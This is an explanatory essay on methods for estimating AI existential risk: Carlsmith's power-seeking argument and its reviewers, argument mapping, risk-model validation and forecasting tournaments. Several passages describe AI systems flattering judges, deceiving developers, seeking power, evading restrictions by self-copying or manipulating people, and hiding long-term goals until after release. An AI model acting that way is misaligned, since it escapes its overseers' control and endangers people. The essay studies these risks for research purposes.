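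Checking matters because developers improve an AI system by rewarding good work. If the judges can't recognise good work, the system may learn to flatter their biases instead. Carlsmith isn't certain that conceptual research will be much harder to automate, because AI systems were already helping him think through philosophical questions in 2025 and researchers don't have to wait for laboratory results. But he worries most about conceptual research because people have a poor record of agreeing on what good conceptual work has shown.

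AI already does very well on tasks where there is a score to improve, but no such score exists for a plan to manage a race between two countries. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in AI models, including deception and flattery. The score was how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour each method closed. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

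Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, ethics, politics and other subjects. They reasoned that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on whether an objection to it is good. Experts rated each critique for qualities such as correctness and how central a point it attacked, and the team then compared AI models' ratings with the experts'.

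One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated the strength of this objection close to 0 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues found this kind of hasty mistake fairly typical. More capable models generally judged better, so current ones may well avoid it, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help.

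The dataset also shows how much time human checking takes. The experts made 1,458 ratings, and a short one took them 5 to 15 minutes. Even if all the ratings had been short, they would have taken 120 to 365 hours of expert work. A model could also do well on the test without understanding the arguments, because the long critiques in the experts' own style were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were more often weak.

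Having AI systems check one another would take less human labour, but they may make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for safety research. Training removes the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so those that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems also share training data and methods, and copies of the same model share all of these. Ten AI-written reports in favour of a slowdown might therefore provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people could draw a badly wrong conclusion from many sound results if they misjudged how far the results depended on each other.

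AI models give very similar answers to at least one strategic question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Newer models' estimates are even closer together. This agreement may reflect good reasoning, but it may also come from training on the same texts, and a funder who polled 20 models couldn't tell which.

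Felipe Csaszar, who studies business strategy, thinks the answer is to make strategy easier to check. In his essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), he compares strategy with chess, where a program learns because it finds out whether it won. He proposes testing AI systems on predictions, such as how a product launch will turn out, and on skills, such as reasoning about cause and effect. He also proposes having experts rate AI-written plans against human ones.

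This already works on business questions with quick answers. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict, while fundraising was still under way, which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best AI model put nearly four in five pairs of projects in the right order, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the 346 managers and three trained investors. But Kickstarter campaigns are numerous and finish within weeks, and predicting which will succeed is different from planning how to make one succeed.

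Teppo Felin, writing in the same collection as Csaszar, argues that AI can't do strategy at all because it learns from the past. He suggests that a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have called Galileo's astronomy wrong. Csaszar replies that people also learn only from the past. Researchers in Zurich have begun to make this testable by training models on texts from before a fixed date, in some cases 1946. One could ask such a model how to prevent a nuclear arms race and compare its advice with what governments later learned. Carlsmith suggests planting a subtle mistake in an argument and seeing whether AI helps people who had missed it to find it. This test needs no history, and it would suit strategic analysis well because the testers know where the mistake is even if nobody knows the right strategy.

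Ozzie Gooen, another of Sempere's six raters, proposes having a future AI system grade the strategies that people or AI systems recommend today. It would grade them on a numerical scale in ten years, or whenever people have a system they trust enough. Meanwhile, forecasters would predict the grades, so decision-makers would get estimates without waiting. The forecasts would take little labour, and the forecasters would have a reason to look past an impressive style.

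The future judge would still not know how another strategy would have turned out, and there would be no grades if humanity went extinct. Suppose a cautious strategy would get a grade of 80 in every future, while a reckless one would get 95 in half of them and kill everyone in the other half. Forecasters whose score depends on the grade would predict 80 for the cautious strategy and 95 for the reckless one. They would need to estimate the chance of extinction separately, and nobody could reward them for getting it right.

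## Mapping and modelling strategic arguments

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires combining dozens of claims about technology, companies and governments, and it is easy to lose track of which ones the answer depends on. An argument map is a diagram that shows how such claims support or undermine one another. Adding probabilities to the claims turns the map into a model, and a computer can then calculate what they imply.

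### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main cruxes in debates about AI alignment, meaning the questions whose answers would change someone's view. Two years later a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander began publishing a much larger version called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR). A laboratory at Johns Hopkins University funded the first year, though members from elsewhere worked as volunteers.

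The team read the literature, asked other researchers for comments and drew a box for each disputed claim. They drew an arrow from one box to another if learning about the first claim would change the probability of the second. An arrow needn't stand for a cause. For example, facts about how human intelligence evolved can change an estimate of how hard AI is to build without affecting AI.

One path through the map starts with whether advanced AI will make and pursue plans. If it does, it is more likely to try to improve itself or design a successor. Whether it tries and whether it could succeed both affect how fast takeoff would be, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

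The map has too many boxes to read at once, so the team grouped them into modules. Some cover the inputs to AI progress, such as computer hardware and competition between developers. These lead to modules on how highly capable AI might come about, how suddenly it would improve, and whether a system trained for one goal might end up pursuing another. Separate modules cover the safety research that might help. The map ends in two kinds of catastrophe. In one, an AI system or a coalition overpowers everyone else, and in the other, people gradually lose control.

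A small invented map shows how people can compare their views. Suppose the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system is 60 percent if takeoff is fast and 30 percent if it is slow, and the probability that people then fail to correct it is 80 percent if takeoff is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. The chance of catastrophe is 48 percent in a fast takeoff and 6 percent in a slow one. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 60 percent likely gets a total risk of about 31 percent, while someone who thinks it is 10 percent likely gets about 10 percent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about one box on the map, the speed of takeoff. That disagreement also affects how much they would value an emergency plan. A plan that halved the chance of failing to correct the system in a fast takeoff would lower the first person's risk estimate by about 14 percentage points and the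 second person's by about two.

For a map with hundreds of boxes, a computer can pick an answer for each box at random, weighted by the probability of each answer, and follow the arrows to an outcome. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how many runs end in catastrophe. The MTAIR team built its map in Analytica, a commercial program that can run these simulations. The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and then compare alignment strategies under different assumptions, such as faster progress in hardware.

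The project got as far as the map and an initial software version that can accept probabilities, both described in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). A funder who wanted a recommendation would still have had to supply the numbers. The project wanted outsiders to put in their own views, but editing the whole map required an expensive licence. Because the arrows can't form a loop, the map can't directly represent feedback, such as accidents leading to regulation that makes accidents rarer.

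### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used far fewer claims and supplied the numbers himself. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He asked whether such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He made each probability conditional on all the earlier premises. The last three columns of the table follow from his figures.

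| Premise | Probability | Running total | Final total if this premise were 20 points lower | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
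| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. It is most sensitive to premises 3 and 5. Taking 20 points off either of them halves the product, while taking 20 points off premise 6 lowers it by only about a fifth. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 to 100 percent would bring the product to almost 13 percent. A reader who puts any premise close to zero doesn't need to estimate the others, because the product will be close to zero too.

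Carlsmith was unsure about premise 3 partly because developers reward a system's visible behaviour and don't directly control its goals. But training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, and tests would reveal many failures before release. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humanity losing control, and that people might well respond effectively after damage on that scale.

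When he tried low and high figures for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. He published only the new total, so readers can't see which premises he had revised. Doubling premise 5 would have been enough to produce the increase, but so would smaller increases in several premises.

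### How other people filled in the premises

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects 12 of the results. The overall estimates run from 0.00002 percent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median is about 3 percent. Open Philanthropy later paid for a similar survey of 21 superforecasters, people selected for excellent records on short-range forecasting questions. These are some of the answers, in percent, with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023:

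| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safety harder | 4. Damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
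| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both put the total risk at 2 percent, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought such systems unlikely by 2070 but very dangerous if they came. The engineer thought they would almost certainly come, and that people would almost certainly prevent serious damage. A survey of total estimates alone would have missed this disagreement. If such systems appeared tomorrow, Wallace's figures would imply a risk of about 17 percent and the engineer's about 2.5 percent.

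Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but his estimate of the total risk was a tenth of Carlsmith's. None of his three disagreements was extreme, but his figures for premises 1, 5 and 6 reduced the total by 62, 50 and 47 percent in turn.

The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's figure, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his. So they expected powerful AI that is hard to make safe, but they also expected people to contain it, and they weren't convinced that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Evidence about how companies and governments respond to AI failures would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than evidence about when the systems will arrive. Carlsmith changed his view only slightly. He found few of the superforecasters'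 written arguments persuasive, and he doubted that a good record on short-range questions means accuracy on long-range ones.

Some of the spread in estimates probably comes from how people interpreted the wording. The superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that the systems in premise 1 would be possible by 2070, but only 40 percent when asked about artificial general intelligence by the same date. Another anonymous reviewer put premise 6 far below 0.1 percent, possibly because of a misreading. But wording can't explain why one informed reader put premise 5 at 0.5 percent and another at 95 percent, a disagreement that splitting the argument into premises revealed but did little to reduce.

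The spread also makes it hard to summarize the group with one number. The mean of the 12 overall estimates is about 17 percent, far above the median of 3 percent, because three of them are very high. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that means are misleading when the probabilities in such a calculation could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk is 1.6 percent, and he thinks it is more likely than not below 3 percent.

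For a funder calculating expected value, though, the mean is usually the right number. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 40 percent, the funder faces a risk of 20 percent. Bates's way of presenting the result is more useful for deciding about research, because it shows how much the funder could gain by finding out which figure is correct.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

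Several reviewers worried that the method itself had lowered the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's reasoning implied a 50 percent chance at each of the other two, or 25 percent overall. Prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74 percent. Yudkowsky thought Silver had failed to imagine how his own view of Trump would change after months of watching him win.

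The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Before anything has happened, each step looks 50 percent likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5 percent. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second becomes 82 percent likely. If the second happens too, the third becomes 89 percent likely. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5 percent, almost three times the first answer.

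Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are. But estimating the later ones means imagining a world where as many as four or five alarming things have already happened, and there are some signs that people can't do this. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1 percent. Neither case is conclusive, because an overall estimate may include other routes to catastrophe, and the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the products.

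A second bias comes from a reluctance to call anything nearly certain. One commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that somebody could add ten trivial conditions to an argument, such as that the universe hasn't ended. A forecaster who gave each of them 99 percent would lower the final probability by about a tenth for no good reason, and one who gave each 90 percent would lower it by almost two-thirds.

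Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is 4.6 percent, close to the original. But by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he admitted that the exercise didn't do much to rule out bias. A stronger test would be to randomly assign reviewers the short or long version and compare their overall probabilities.

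Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith's figures imply a 13 percent chance that premise 1 is true and premise 2 false, and a 31 percent chance that the first two premises are true and the third false. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of the first group of futures and 5 percent of the second end in catastrophe, they would add 1.3 and 1.6 points, raising the total from 5.1 to 8 percent. Carlsmith himself would add only a point or two for all such routes, and he describes the product as a lower bound.

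Soares, who calls 5 percent "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, would instead list what has to go right for humanity to survive. That can bias the answer just as badly in the other direction. If survival takes six successes and a cautious forecaster gives each 90 percent, the risk is 47 percent. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which discusses a later model, says Carlsmith's structure is biased towards optimism but doesn't consider a structure biased towards pessimism the solution. Building the model both ways and investigating any large difference seems more sensible than choosing one.

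### Whether a model contains the argument

Even an unbiased model may be unsuitable for judging an argument. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) propose in *Extinction Risks from AI* that a model can help to assess an argument only if it contains the dynamics on which the argument relies.

They illustrate this with a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model that could settle this has to include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and give the flight time, but it doesn't have to be accurate. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for assessing Bob's argument, however well it describes the engine.

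A model can include all of this but leave out the Moon's width, and then nobody can tell whether the Moon moves far enough for the rocket to miss. The test can therefore rule models out, but it can't show that a model is good enough.

Kovarik and colleagues apply the test to the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The argument is that people can't specify exactly what they value, so a powerful AI system would have a slightly wrong goal. The system would take apart its surroundings for resources, which would kill people because they need those surroundings to live, and it would get around any restrictions placed on it.

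Part of the argument is that harm is hard to define, so a model for assessing the argument can't just give the AI a "help" button and a "harm" button. It must be possible to change or destroy almost everything in the model, and humanity must be able to die out. The AI must also have some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or manipulating people. The characters in the video game *The Sims*, for instance, react too rigidly to represent people an AI might manipulate.

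A mathematical proof would also require experts to work out the AI's best strategy in the model. They can do that for small, simple problems, but each of the other requirements makes the model more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the danger is real, but they warn that current scientific methods might be unable to detect it.

Carlsmith's six numbers fail this test for much of his own argument. His report discusses AI systems that deceive their developers, companies that cut corners to keep up, and early accidents that prompt people to act, but none of these is a variable in the calculation. The numbers reflect his judgement of them, so a critic can't use the product to check that judgement or to work out what would happen if a law required companies to report AI accidents. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who reviewed the report, wanted a separate premise for early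 accidents. That would help in estimating the effect of such a law, but reviewers would have another number to guess. The MTAIR map has boxes for more of these dynamics but had few of the numbers.

### Letting AI draw the map

MTAIR was difficult partly because mapping arguments took a lot of labour, and AI can now do some of that work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system in which a language model first reads a text and lists its claims and how they depend on one another. The model then adds probabilities to turn the list into a Bayesian network, a map in which each claim has a probability for every combination of answers to the claims it depends on. Meyer tried the system on Carlsmith's report and says it did in minutes what had taken people weeks, though he calls the extraction imperfect and the checks on it preliminary.

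Carlsmith's report is an easy test in one respect, because it already lists its premises and their probabilities. Most strategic writing contains few numbers. An AI model that turns such a text into a network has to supply the missing probabilities, and readers may mistake its guesses for the writer's views.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, avoid that problem by extracting arguments without probabilities. They used three language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes from 2018 to 2026. Two of the models worked separately, and the third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. They found 1,943 conclusions, each typically supported by about five premises, and sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Then they paired optimists with pessimists, including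 people who had never met, and looked for where their premises conflicted.

One pair is Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven conflicts between them. Four would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so little of their disagreement comes from differences in values.

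In the debate about existential risk, 40 percent of the conflicts that did not merely follow from others were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, and 11 percent about values. Only 19 percent were about present facts, although these made up 39 percent of the premises. If this is right, research on how AI failures spread, or on how fast AI improves, could narrow the dispute more than further discussion of what today's systems can do.

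The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of strategists, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that move them. A more serious problem is that speakers leave premises unstated. The language models had to fill in at least one for 76 percent of the conclusions, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. The models may have filled those gaps with values that most people share, which would hide some disagreements. Two human reviewers did check 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation. The study also covers opinions about how dangerous AI is, and people who came to agree on that could still disagree about whether to slow it down.

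### Checking a model of something that hasn't happened

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with flood models, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. Twenty-two experts discussed this problem at a workshop in 2026, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that validation was among the least developed parts of the field. The paper mainly covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control.

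The experts didn't agree on what standard a model should have to meet, but they suggested two checks, though a model can pass both and still be wrong. Modellers can vary each input and see whether the result changes much. If it doesn't, an error in that input matters less. They can also ask different experts to estimate the inputs and see whether the same inputs are the most important each time. Carlsmith's model would probably fail this second check, since the premise that lowers the final probability most is the first for Wallace, the fourth for the anonymous engineer and the third for Thorstad.

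Experiments can test a single step in a model. Researchers can, for example, give some novice hackers an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how many complete an attack. If the model had predicted a much larger difference, the modellers would know which number to correct. Jackson and colleagues consider such experiments underexplored. They also recommend keeping a list of a model's assumptions and the evidence for each, so that a new AI system or kind of attack prompts a review of the assumptions it affects.

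More detail doesn't necessarily make a model better, because each added input could be correlated with all the others. A model with five inputs has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating all the correlations would require data that nobody has, so some of the experts preferred simpler models that are at least right to within a factor of ten.

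They also expected the field to need several models. Two models may give very different figures for the expected damage and still rank three safety measures in the same order. That ranking would be enough for a funder choosing among the measures, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know the total risk. Most models tend to underestimate it because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong.

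The same approach could test parts of Carlsmith's argument. Sales will show whether customers want AI that makes its own plans, which bears on premise 2, and experiments on trained systems can provide evidence about premise 3. Premise 5 is much harder to test, although it influences the total as much as any other premise and the reviewers disagreed widely about it. The closest evidence is how well people correct smaller failures. But as Carlsmith notes, a system with long-term goals might wait for years after its release before acting on them, so even a long record of successful corrections could be misleading.

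## Finding out why informed people disagree

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report each estimated the probabilities of his six premises without having to respond to one another. Debate might have resolved some of their disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and asked them to try to resolve their differences through debate.

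### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general, and the others were superforecasters. They estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100, answered dozens of shorter-range questions and wrote down their reasons. They also worked in teams, where they argued through written comments.

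The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers needed another incentive because forecasters can't be rewarded in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction. The bonuses gave participants a reason to understand the other side as well as persuade it.

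Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. The two groups' forecasts about nuclear war were much closer, and they often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

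Participants partly blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies. Another suspected that belonging to a camp had made people stubborn. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so fewer experts were left to persuade others.

The dropouts also make the result harder to interpret. A commenter suggested that experts who stay in such a tournament are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42 percent of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. We therefore can't tell from the tournament whether the experts were more worried because they knew more or because their group included more people already inclined to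 worry.

Estimates of very low probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One staff member at the institute thought tournament participants would be less affected, since many had settled views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter.

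### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and one main question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, while moderators encourage each side to describe the other fairly.

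There were 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute began looking for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

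Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays that made the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. Over the eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
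|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it would be wrong to say that the group became more worried. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change that would have happened without the project. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason. The arguments between the groups probably explain only a small part of the concerned group's fall from 25 to 20 percent.

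Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have understood each other, or they might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about the next few years but disagreed about the decades after that. Or they might have thought about the world differently in general, which would divide them on other subjects too.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case using points the sceptics had made themselves, that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be technically hard and why companies might be careless. The research team itself judged how well the summaries matched.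 A harder test would be to ask outsiders to guess which side wrote each summary.

Some participants still felt misunderstood, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" fits better. The choice of participants also matters, because the institute had recruited sceptics who had already argued about AI for months in 2022 without becoming worried, and who were therefore unlikely to be persuaded by more argument.

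### Measuring a crux

To find out whether the groups disagreed about the near future, participants and researchers collected about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe is if the event doesn't happen.

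They could do this because, by the law of total probability, a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer.

Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25 percent and gives some reassuring event a 20 percent chance. Their forecast falls to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't, since the two forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average to the original 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A sceptic who starts at 1 percent might have a different crux, an alarming event that also has a 20 percent chance. Their forecast rises to 3.37 percent if it happens and falls to 0.41 percent if it doesn't.

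The simplest way to compare these cruxes is by how far each person expects their probability estimate to move. The concerned person expects a change of 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points, and the sceptic expects 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. This comparison is unfair to the sceptic, whose crux looks only an eighth as informative. Someone at 1 percent can't expect to move by more than about 2 points even if an oracle tells them whether the catastrophe will happen, because the oracle will almost certainly say no.

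Rosenberg and colleagues therefore compare each crux with the oracle. Their figures match a standard measure of uncertainty, H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 50 percent and zero when *p* is 0 or 100 percent. An oracle would remove all of a person's uncertainty, so a crux's score is the share of that uncertainty the person expects its answer to remove. The concerned person's uncertainty falls by about 5 percent, from 0.562 to an average of 0.533. The sceptic's falls by about 9 percent, from 0.056 to 0.051, so the sceptic's crux is more informative by this measure.

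The two examples are typical of participants' best cruxes. The median score for each participant's highest-scoring question was 5.29 percent in the concerned group and 9.53 percent among the sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information, but it measures changes in belief, and a funder needs to know whether a decision will change. Suppose a funder pays for safety research whenever the risk is above 1 percent. A funder who shares the concerned person's forecasts will pay whether the answer to the crux brings the risk to 6.2 or 29.7 percent, so the answer doesn't affect the decision. A funder who shares the sceptic's forecasts will pay at 3.37 percent but not at 0.41 percent, so the answer matters to them even though it moves the forecast by only a percentage point or two.

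Many popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person in both groups said their forecast wouldn't change if American economic growth averaged 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. The sceptics gave more weight to whether someone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether an AI system would interfere in an election on its own initiative. The concerned group gave more weight to progress in alignment and to war between major powers.

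A breakthrough in mathematics wouldn't have changed their estimates much either. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance, and the median concerned participant a 10 percent chance, that AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. If that happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant at 20 percent, the same figures as at the end of the project.

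People may not react to events as they predict, though. In 2023, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little. Within weeks, three of them lowered their forecasts because of growing political attention.

### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

Even if both sides would learn a lot from a crux, it may not bring them closer together. Suppose the concerned person and the sceptic in the example were thinking about the same event. They start 24 points apart. If the event happens, they end up 2.83 points apart, and if it doesn't, 29.29 points apart. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, which is still 24 points.

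This isn't a coincidence. Call the concerned person's forecast *a* now, *a*₁ if the event happens and *a*₀ if it doesn't, and call the sceptic's forecasts *b*, *b*₁ and *b*₀. If both give the event probability *q*, the law of total probability says that *a* = *qa*₁ + (1 − *q*)*a*₀ and *b* = *qb*₁ + (1 − *q*)*b*₀. As long as the concerned person remains the more worried of the two, the expected gap is

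*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = *a* − *b*.

Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect that learning whether it happens will narrow the gap between their forecasts, however much each would learn from it. If the same person would have the higher forecast whatever the answer, the expected gap is the one they started with. If one of the answers would reverse whose forecast is higher, the expected gap is larger.

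The best shared crux in the study was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It worked because the groups disagreed about how likely this was. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this crux was at least as good as any other.

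Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a pair they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities but falls to 20.9 under Blake's, because Blake thinks METR will probably find nothing and Yael will then become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities into one of about 22 percent and report that resolving the crux would remove 5.35 percent of the disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7.

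Blake's view would hardly change whether or not METR finds the abilities, and if it does, the two would disagree more than they do now. The "5 percent" is mostly a sceptic's prediction that the other side will become less worried.

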